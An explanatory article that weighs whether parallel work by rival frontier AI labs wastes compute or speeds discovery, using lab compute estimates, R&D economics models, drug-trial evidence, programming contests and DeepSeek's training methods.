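# Do rival AI labs waste resources by working in parallel, or speed discovery?

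## What rival AI labs spend their computing power on

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The five with the most computing power are all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (known as xAI until SpaceX bought it). They build similar large, general-purpose models that write, code and answer questions, and they keep most of the research behind them secret.

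People who study the industry disagree about how rival labs working in parallel affect progress. Some think the labs repeat each other's work. Others think that separate attempts discover more than a single attempt would, or that rivalry makes every lab try harder. A few would prefer one pooled project. Who is right depends largely on how the labs use their compute, the computing capacity for developing and running AI.

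### From one model to the next

A lab produces the model it releases to the public in one long computation, called the final training run. Thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

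Before the final training run, labs spend computing power on a long search for improvements. Researchers try an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a new way of rewarding the model for correct answers, on a small model, where a test takes less computing power. They then try it on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Labs also use existing models to write training material for new ones, called synthetic data, and rehearse the final run in "derisking runs". Some of this work produces nothing the public can use, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, a model Meta never released. Its training run used 32,000 H100 chips and was Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025.

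Labs also use compute to answer users after a model is released. Developing a model and serving it are becoming harder to separate, because the labs' own researchers are now heavy users. Emberson values that use at the prices outside customers pay in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. An agent that writes code for an experiment runs on the same sort of chips as one that helps a customer, but its work counts as research.

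### How much each lab has

Because the labs use different chips, their computing power is compared in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts a fleet by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The table gives December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover research, training and serving users together.

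| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some of the table's estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix of models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives a similar total, 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI, which is not a neutral source, told its own investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. The figures for Google and Meta are uncertain because both companies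 also use their enormous fleets of chips for advertising, recommendations and (in Google's case) cloud customers, and neither publishes the share that goes to its frontier lab. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's share of Google's working AI chips runs from about a third to two thirds. SpaceXAI's number is the most reliable, though the documentation's median of 635,000 is slightly higher than the launch table's.

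So the top two could easily be in the reverse order. Epoch AI also attributes a large part of the world's AI compute to none of these labs.

The figures for 2026 are less complete, but they all indicate growth. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year, even after SpaceX rented its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to the share prospectus described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for all of 2025 was $6.8 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025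 figure. Anthropic has probably closed much of the spending gap with OpenAI.

### Experiments and final runs

Labs use much of this capacity to serve users, which has no bearing on whether they repeat each other's research. If Anthropic closed, its customers would need another company's chips to answer their questions. The relevant part is research compute, which is all the compute a lab spends on developing models. It took about half of OpenAI's total in 2025 and a larger share in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025.

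In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs' share of research compute at only 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. They found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses disclosed what they had spent on research compute: $141 million and $216 million over the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu used. The cost of the final runs took more work. For each released model, Denain and Wu estimated the number of arithmetic operations in its training and converted that number into money:

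cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that most training achieves 15% to 35% utilization, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed reached in practice. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and usually a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that of Nvidia's H800 chip. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The same run costs $1.2 million at the favorable ends of both ranges and $5.6 million at the unfavorable ends. To reflect this uncertainty in the final shares, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of values. They also matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, since a lab pays for a model before releasing it.

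These estimates have many weaknesses. The sample is only three companies, and of those only OpenAI is among the five in the table. OpenAI's accounts came from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The documents also spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. Assuming three years would raise OpenAI's research compute to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8%, so that guess does not matter much. Z.ai's disclosed spending leaves out hardware the company owns. For reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, the study's main text gives a utilization range of 5% to 20%, while the appendix gives 1% to 10%. Lower utilization makes a final run more expensive, so this discrepancy could shift the shares for models that relied heavily on that stage.

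The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone looks for a bug, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending. None of these problems looks large enough to overturn the basic finding. Epoch AI would have to have underestimated the cost of final runs by a factor of five for them to make up half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

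A lab can use less compute on a new model's final training run even as the total compute for developing the model grows. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Even if five labs each train a nearly identical flagship model, cancelling four of those runs would save only a small part of the labs' research compute, assuming the other labs resemble OpenAI. If OpenAI's 2024 split still held at the end of 2025, about 870,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents would have gone to research. Less than a tenth of those would have gone to final training runs, and the remaining 790,000 or so to exploration. Most of the work that rivals might be repeating is in that exploration, and outsiders can see almost none of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the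 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how labs allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

### Duplication and spillover

Here, duplication means work that yields a finding another lab already has or would have supplied in time. Suppose Anthropic spends a month learning that some mix of training data works badly, and Google DeepMind had already learned this in the spring. Anthropic's month was duplication, even though DeepMind told nobody and Anthropic had no way to find out. Two labs can work on the same problem without duplication if they try different methods and learn different things.

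Spillover is a benefit one lab gets from another lab's research without paying for it. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens. Ideas spread through publications and rumors. A competitor can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) or study its behavior to work out how its makers built it. Sometimes it is enough to learn that something is possible. A lab that knows which experiments succeeded can skip the ones that failed, so it may be able to reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost.

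Spillovers are possible because several labs can use the same idea at once, but not the same chips. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, and while Anthropic's jobs run on those chips, SpaceXAI's cannot. But if SpaceXAI discovered a better training method and Anthropic learned of it, both could use it fully at the same time. SpaceXAI would lose its lead over Anthropic, which may be worth a great deal, but it would still have the method. Economists call goods that can be shared in this way nonrival. Five labs that want to run five large experiments at once need five sets of chips, but they don't need to pay for the same discovery five times.

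Denain and Wu looked for spillover in their own numbers. A company behind the frontier should be able to copy what works, skip much of the exploration and put more of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. The MiniMax result is also fragile because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low, since the total still includes the research behind Hailuo, but the drop shows that a sample of three companies is too small to settle much.

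### Wasted money, slower discovery and harm to society

People who argue about rival labs often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the rivalry wastes money, whether it slows discovery, and whether it leaves society worse off.

If two labs each spend $100 million testing the same training method and both learn that it works, $100 million is wasted in the sense that one lab could have kept its money if the other had shared the result.

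Whether the duplication slowed discovery depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. If the second lab would have tested a different method, the two labs produced one finding when they could have produced two. But the second lab's investors may have put up the $100 million only because they hoped to beat the first lab. In that case, they wouldn't have invested without the rivalry, and nothing would have been discovered any sooner. The second lab might also have finished first, in which case the duplicated effort produced the finding sooner.

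Harm to society is an even broader question because it includes what customers pay, how many companies control the technology, and how carefully they test it, none of which would appear in a budget or a record of discoveries. Faster discovery is not necessarily a benefit here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development, and Anthropic expects its own measurements would shift if that happened. Someone who worries about that pace could accept that the labs waste billions of dollars repeating each other's experiments, and that this slows them down, and still not want the repetition to stop.

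## The case that parallel efforts mostly waste resources

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A factory owner, by contrast, can at least double output by doubling the machines, workers and materials. People who think that rival AI labs mostly waste resources believe that a lot of AI research produces duplicate discoveries.

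### The idea production function

Growth economists have a standard equation for the problem. It comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which set out to repair an earlier family of models. Those models predicted that economies with more researchers would grow faster, and the record of industrialized countries did not fit. Jones proposed a different rule for how research turns into ideas:

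new ideas per year = δ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the stock of existing knowledge. R is research input, which Jones measured by the number of researchers. For an AI lab, it would also include compute. The constant δ (delta) sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier to find, and negative if people found the easy ideas first and left the hard ones.

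The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage by which research progress speeds up when the research input at a given time rises by one percent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas found in a year. If λ is 0.5, the pace grows with the square root of research input, so four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas, and the average researcher is half as productive. If λ is 0.25, doubling the pace takes sixteen times as many researchers.

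Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect and attribute it to duplication. Some duplication is accidental, as when two researchers separately discover the same improvement to inkjet printing, and some is deliberate, as when companies race to be first with a more powerful computer chip.

The five largest frontier labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total. If λ were 0.5 and every lab gave research the same share of its chips, all five together would progress only about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI alone. Even this overstates the gain, because the equation treats A as a single stock of knowledge that every researcher can draw on, while labs that keep secrets each work from a smaller stock.

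But the equation has no term for the number of labs. One company that owned all 6.1 million H100-equivalents would probably also have a λ below 1, since its researchers would sometimes get in each other's way and some experiments would have to wait for the results of others. To blame the loss on rivalry, you need a reason to think separate labs will repeat each other's work even when they know they are doing it.

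### Why a race attracts too many firms

Loury (1979) gave such a reason in *Market Structure And Innovation*, which models several identical firms pursuing the same invention. Each firm pays a sum up front, and the larger the sum, the better its chance of finishing at any given moment. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize.

A firm deciding whether to join the race compares its cost with the prize multiplied by its chance of winning. Much of that chance comes from reducing the other firms' chances. If the new firm wins, another would usually have made the same discovery a bit later, so society gains only the time saved. But the firm still counts the full prize in its decision because it would receive all of it.

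Suppose an invention is worth $10 billion to both the winner and society. Entering the race costs a lab $1 billion. A lab working alone would need five years on average, and each year of delay reduces the invention's value by about 10%. With n labs in the race, the invention's expected value today is $10 billion × 2n ÷ (2n + 1), and each lab can expect an equal share of it.

| Labs in the race | Average wait | Expected value of the invention | Each lab's expected prize | Total spending | Net gain to society |
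|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | $6.67 billion | $6.67 billion | $1 billion | $5.67 billion |
| 2 | 2.5 years | $8.00 billion | $4.00 billion | $2 billion | $6.00 billion |
| 5 | 1 year | $9.09 billion | $1.82 billion | $5 billion | $4.09 billion |
| 9 | 6.7 months | $9.47 billion | $1.05 billion | $9 billion | $0.47 billion |
| 10 | 6 months | $9.52 billion | $0.95 billion | $10 billion | –$0.48 billion |

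Society does best with two labs, but nine will enter, because only a tenth would expect to win less than it spends. The fifth lab, for example, spends $1 billion for an expected prize of $1.82 billion, but its entry adds only $0.2 billion to the value of the invention. The remaining $1.62 billion comes out of what the other four labs could have expected to win.

The example fixes each lab's budget, but the firms in Loury's model also choose how much to spend. Each spends more than would be best for the group because it ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances. In a related 1980 paper, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when firms do research to lower their production costs, an industry can spend too much in total even though no single firm lowers its costs enough, because the firms all pay separately for the same improvements.

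The race speeds up discovery but wastes money. In Loury's model, the first discovery comes sooner as more firms join, even though each firm spends less. In the example, nine labs finish almost two years earlier than two would, but the seven extra labs cost $7 billion and add about $1.5 billion to the invention's value. Greater impatience would justify more labs, though not nine. If the discount rate were 50% a year instead of 10%, the best number would be three, and seven would enter.

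Loury also assumed that the firms' attempts are independent, so each new firm adds some chance of an early success. If all the labs followed the same plan and made the same mistakes, the extra labs wouldn't even speed up discovery.

Several frontier AI labs sell competing models at the same time, so the lab that finishes second still has a product, unlike the loser of a patent race. This weakens the incentive to race but doesn't remove it. A lab whose new model is slightly better than a rival's can win customers who were already fairly happy. It then earns all the revenue from those customers, even though it has given them only a slight improvement. Economists call this business stealing, and it makes research worth more to a company than to society.

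### Repeated dead ends

The waste argument fits AI best in exploratory work, which takes up most of a lab's research compute. Each lab tests for itself which changes still help at a larger scale, and has a commercial reason to keep the results secret. Labs have even less reason to publish failures. Rivals can study the effects of a successful method once it is in a product, but they usually have no way to learn about a failed one. The next lab with the same idea therefore has to spend its own compute to find out that it doesn't work.

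*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) describes the same pattern across science. Researchers get credit for being first, so they hold back their results, and several groups end up testing the same hypothesis. They often don't share negative results either. Oyama and colleagues expect AI agents to add to the problem if many of them run experiments without seeing what the others have tried. Trammell gives another reason to worry, which is that copies of one model have highly correlated biases and currently think much more alike than a human team of the same size. *MACC* proposes a shared board where agents would post their experiments, but it doesn't measure how often experiments are repeated. Outsiders can't count the repeated experiments at AI labs either.

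The drug industry offers better evidence because its failures are public. Companies have to list many trials in public registries, and they usually disclose in a press release or financial filing when they abandon a drug. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used these records to follow drugs in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is typically the first major test of whether a treatment works, and about one in six drugs that start it eventually wins approval in the United States. Krieger looked at what companies did with their own projects after a rival's project failed, allowing for the rate at which projects normally end.

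How companies responded to a rival's failure depended on how similar the two drugs were. When both drugs targeted the same disease through the same biological mechanism, the failure more than doubled the rate at which companies dropped their own projects. When only the mechanism was the same, the rate rose by 18%. When only the disease was the same, the failure had no effect on average, although it encouraged companies to continue in markets with few competitors. In most cases, companies gave more weight to what the failure implied about their own drug than to the advantage of losing a rival.

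In the spring of 2018, for instance, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another such drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Two drugs with the same flaw might also fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. Krieger tried several ways of separating such cases from real reactions to news, and shared flaws did not seem to explain the results. By a rough calculation, companies that couldn't learn from each other's failures would have kept phase II trials going for another 1,683 project-quarters, an increase of 3.7%. They would have spent more than $2 billion on that extra trial time instead of on other research. Later inventors seem to learn from failures as well. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical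 R&D* reports that patents from terminated drug projects receive more citations than patents with no trial information, though fewer than patents from successful projects.

AI labs have no comparable registry of training experiments. If Google DeepMind gave up on a method, Anthropic would have no announcement to react to.

Still, 3.7% is weak evidence that an industry without disclosure would waste most of its effort. The figure probably understates what disclosure saves, since it leaves out trials that companies never started because a rival had already failed. But phase II trials can last for years, which gives companies plenty of time to learn of a rival's failure, while many AI experiments would be over before the news came.

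Krieger also found that companies seemed more willing to try risky drugs when more rivals were working on the same mechanism, because any one of those rivals might supply an early warning. This is evidence against the idea that parallel projects are wasteful in themselves. If the same holds for AI, much of the waste comes from secrecy, and labs could reduce it by publishing their failures while still competing.

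### Whether companies do too little research anyway

Many economists would reply that companies do too little research, even allowing for repetition. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, worked out how the benefit to society relates to figures that other economists had already collected. They imagined a country that consumes slightly less this year and spends the money on research and development (R&D). Next year, it cuts R&D by just enough to return the stock of ideas to where it would have been. The extra consumption this allows is the social return on the original investment.

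Earlier studies estimated the return on R&D by comparing industries' productivity growth with the share of output they spent on R&D. The estimates averaged about 28% a year when they covered only an industry's own research, and nearly 100% when they included research by the industries that supplied it. Jones and Williams showed that such estimates are lower bounds on the true return to society. In a draft, Jones and Williams (1997) compared a cautious estimate of 30% with the 7% that investors earn on ordinary capital, and concluded that the best level of R&D was more than four times the actual level. They changed this to at least two to four times in the published version.

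These figures already allow for duplication. In the model, the return that such studies estimate is approximately

λ × productivity growth ÷ R&D's share of output

so if researchers repeated each other's work a great deal, λ would be low and the estimated return would be low with it.

In their 1999 paper, Jones and Williams checked the answer by a different method. They built a model economy with two forces that make companies do too little research and two that make them do too much, and set most of its values from American data. The result depends heavily on λ. This table gives their figures for an interest rate of 7%:

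| λ | Best level of R&D ÷ actual level |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.17 |
| 1.00 | 2.55 |

Jones and Williams also removed the four forces one at a time. Inventors normally receive only part of what their inventions are worth to customers, and if they received all of it, companies would do 140% more research. Rewarding inventors for the help they give later researchers would increase research by 16% to 36%. Without business stealing, research would fall by 24%. If companies had to take account of duplication, they would cut research by a fraction 1 – λ, or half when λ is 0.5. In this model, duplication is the main reason companies might do too much research, but the benefit to customers usually outweighs it.

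This is a good answer to anyone who thinks society spends too much on research, but a much weaker answer to the complaint about parallel labs. At a λ of 0.5, Jones and Williams find that companies should do two-thirds more research, and that duplication by itself leads them to do twice as much as they otherwise would. A country in that position should want more research in total and less duplication.

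Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to separate how companies' research helps other companies from how it hurts them. They treated two American firms as close in technology if they held patents in the same fields, and close in the market if they sold products in the same industries. For each firm, they added up the research of all the others twice, first giving more weight to firms with similar technology and then to competitors. A boom in a field could lift every firm in it and be mistaken for a spillover, so they used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to any boom. They found that the help was much larger than the harm, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

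*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) updates the original study with data on 1,985 firms through 2015. It estimates a social return of 57.7% and a private return of 13.6%. As in the original study, competitors' research lowered a firm's market value, but in the update it also lowered the firm's patenting. One weakness is that the apparent effect of technology spillovers on market value fell by two-thirds when Lucking and colleagues relied on the tax changes alone. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) still finds little consensus on the size of these benefits or on how to measure spillovers.

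### Why frontier labs may differ from the average firm

Part of the economists' reply applies to AI. Customers probably get more value from AI models than they pay for, as they do with most inventions, so the labs may well do less research than would be best for their customers. That is a reason to want better models, but it doesn't determine how many labs should run the same tests to produce them.

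The rest of the reply depends on averages across very different companies. Many firms share a technology with companies they don't compete with, which is how Bloom and colleagues could separate the ways one firm's research helps other firms from the ways it harms them. The frontier labs use similar technology and sell to the same customers. Each lab's research should both help and harm its rivals a lot, so the average for American industry is a poor guide to whether the help or the harm is larger.

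All the firms in the update had also applied for patents, which require inventors to publish how their inventions work. AI labs depend more on secrecy. If they keep their secrets, rivals get less help from each other's research and repeat more of it, although many AI findings leak.

λ may be lower for the labs as well. Across a whole economy, additional researchers can spread out over medicines, batteries, software and thousands of other problems. Additional researchers at the frontier labs mostly work on making one kind of model better, which leaves them more chances to step on each other's toes. In Jones and Williams's table, the case for more research has disappeared by the time λ falls to 0.25.

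The type of research matters too. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) linked drug candidates to chemically similar drugs that came later. Novel candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful drugs, but incremental candidates are easier for a company to evaluate. If competition pushes AI labs toward safe variations on a shared design, much of their spending goes to the research that helps others least, and the average return on R&D would overstate society's return on that spending.

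## The case that several independent attempts find more

Duplicating a discovery looks wasteful only after one lab has made it. Before then, nobody knows which lab's approach will work, so a second attempt guards against the failure of the first.

### Testing several designs at once

The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Richard Nelson's study of how the US Air Force should develop new weapons, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). Nelson concluded that running competing projects through the early, cheap stages of development could be worthwhile, especially when the Air Force wanted a large advance, didn't know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

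Nelson illustrated the point in a 1961 article with the example of a fighter plane, which Scherer (2011) retells in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months, though it will still work in the end. The Air Force can build several prototypes but finishes only one plane, choosing a good design if it has one.

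With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table. The last column adds $1 million for each month of waiting.

| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
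|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 5 | 92% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |

Developing a plane with two prototypes is faster than with one. It is also cheaper, because the second prototype costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million in later development. A third prototype makes the plane more expensive but is still worth building if a month's delay costs $1 million.

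Scherer points out that Nelson left out a cheaper plan. The Air Force could build one prototype at a time and start another only if the last design was poor. With a limit of three prototypes, this plan costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. If delay costs $1 million a month, the total is about $146 million, which is $9 million more than building three at once. So parallel attempts mainly save time. Scherer calculates that more of them are worthwhile when success is very valuable and any one attempt is likely to fail. Both conditions seem to hold for the harder problems in AI research.

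Rival companies don't automatically get Nelson's savings, which depend on the Air Force abandoning the losing designs after the prototype stage. If two companies each developed their own plane to the end, the first plane would still be ready after 50.8 months on average, but together they would have spent $180 million instead of $88 million. AI labs would get more of the savings if each dropped its own method when it learned that a rival had a better one.

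### Five labs and a 20% chance

Suppose five labs each have a 20% chance of finding a new training method. If their attempts are independent, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one lab succeeds 67% of the time. If all five try the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%, the same as with one lab. If these two cases are equally likely, the chance that at least one lab succeeds is 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 20%, or 44%.

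| How the labs choose | Chance that at least one succeeds | Average number of successes | Average number of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 67% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Half chance of the same bet | 44% | 1 | 0.56 |
| All make the same bet | 20% | 1 | 0.80 |

In every row, the five labs average one success between them, because five times 20% is one. When they all make the same bet, they succeed or fail together, so four of every five successes are duplicates. But even when the labs are fully independent, a third of their successes are duplicates. The discovery of the same method by two AI labs is therefore very weak evidence of whether they were choosing their projects badly.

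Each extra lab also adds less than the one before. The first independent lab raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and the fifth raises it by only 8.

Labs can do better by dividing up the methods than by choosing independently. If exactly one of five methods works and each of five labs tries a different one, each lab still has a 20% chance of success, but the group is certain to find the method and duplicates no work. The labs would have to know what the others were trying to divide the methods this way.

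The example treats every success as equally valuable, which probably understates the benefit of extra attempts. In the samples that Scherer cites, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the profits. If a few discoveries account for most of the value, a second lab that finds a different method may add a lot even when the first has already succeeded.

### Why rivals may choose similar projects

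The labs choose their own projects, so how much they gain from working in parallel depends on those choices. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, accept that parallel research need not be wasteful and that society should tolerate some duplicate discoveries. But they argue that competing firms choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

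In one model, two firms each pick a project. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, while unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the firm that produces it takes the whole prize. When a firm picks a more unusual project, its rival is more likely to succeed if that project fails. Society benefits because it gets the discovery whichever firm succeeds, but the firm ignores this benefit because it earns nothing from its rival's success.

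For example, suppose two labs can both use a standard method with a 30% chance of working. If both choose it, they will succeed or fail together and split any prize, so each can expect 15% of it. If one lab instead tried an unusual method with an independent 15% chance, the chance of at least one success would rise from 30% to 40.5%. But the lab that switched could expect only 12.75% of the prize, while its rival's expected share would rise to 27.75%. Both labs therefore stay with the standard method.

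This happens only if the unusual method is less attractive in some way. If it also had a 30% chance of working, either lab would switch. In a related model, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer similarity for its own sake. But AI labs probably are at some disadvantage when they use an unusual method, since their software and their engineers' experience are built around the standard designs.

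The labs' choice of method also depends on what happens after a tie. Suppose two successful labs would start a price war that left each with only a quarter of the prize. If both used the standard method, each could expect 7.5% of the prize. A lab that switched could expect 11.6%, so the labs would choose different methods. According to *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), more intense competition made firms develop a wider variety of research projects with less duplication, while a merger reduced both duplication and variety.

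The merger result is the main reply to Dasgupta and Maskin, who compared rival firms with an ideal choice of projects. A real manager in charge of all the research might try fewer approaches than the rivals did. Scherer's explanation is that an organization running several attempts may favor certain broad approaches, so its attempts overlap more than independent ones would. But a single organization can still try varied approaches. The US atomic bomb program began with five ways of making bomb material and took four into production. It dropped the centrifuge, which had been one of its two favorites less than a year earlier.

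Dasgupta and Maskin called their own conclusion tentative, and newer work hasn't settled the question. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, modeled firms that use AI to combine ideas from different fields. AI makes ambitious combinations easier, but it helps rivals overtake each success sooner, leaving less time to profit from it. Once firms have automated enough of their research, they may turn to safer, more incremental ideas. If frontier labs behave this way, rivalry would push them toward the same small improvements, and adding labs would help less than the 67% figure implies.

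### Evidence from programming contests

Researchers can't easily test the effect of adding another frontier AI lab, but they can compare contests of different sizes. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses data on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007 from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. TopCoder split contestants into online rooms, where they competed against the others in their room and had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Several rooms worked on each problem, so the data included 9,661 contests to compare.

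Room sizes varied largely by chance. TopCoder aimed for 20 people in each room, but contestants rarely divided evenly into twenties, and some who signed up never appeared. Almost all rooms had between 15 and 20 people. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' past ratings.

They also separated problems in one area of programming, which usually had a standard solution, from problems that combined several areas. One of the simpler problems asked how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82% of the submitted answers were correct. A harder one, about a basketball game, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. One contestant wrote afterward that almost everybody had done it differently.

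The table shows how each additional competitor changed the scores, which averaged about 283 points.

| Type of problem | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | –4.6 | –0.9 |
| One area | –8.1 | –5.5 |
| Several areas | –2.3 | +2.2 |

Boudreau and colleagues attribute the lower averages to reduced effort, since each person in a larger room has less chance of winning, but they couldn't observe effort directly. The best score held up better than the average because a larger room has more chances of producing an exceptional answer. On problems that combined several areas, this outweighed the loss of effort.

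The difference between the two types of problem is fairly well supported, but the 2.2-point gain is less certain. The study's standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so more competitors may have had no effect on the best answers to uncertain problems.

But these rooms already held 15 to 20 people. If each contestant had an independent 20% chance of success, the second would add 16 percentage points to the room's chance and the twentieth would add 0.3. The study is therefore a harsh test of the argument for having five labs instead of one. The loss of effort may not carry over to frontier labs either. *Performance Responses To Competition Across Skill-Levels In Rank Order Tournaments* (Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti) found that most contestants did worse when they faced more competition, while the most skilled did better.

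### Where AI methods came from

People who think independent attempts matter in AI often point to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with much less compute than OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two of DeepSeek's methods as examples of good research by labs with less funding.

One is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores a set of numbers for every earlier word, and in a long text these take up a lot of a chip's memory. MLA stores them in compressed form.

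The other is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. PPO, an earlier method from OpenAI, typically trains a second model to predict how well the first will do, then rewards answers that beat the prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second model. Instead, the first model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct, training makes answers like those two more likely and answers like the other six less likely.

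Both methods save compute, which DeepSeek had more reason to do than its richer rivals. Epoch AI suggests that labs short of compute are also more willing to risk trying unusual methods, because a failure wastes more compute when the training run is enormous. So a poorer lab may help the industry partly by trying different methods.

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed about as well as V3 or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and MLA was only one of several techniques behind the savings.

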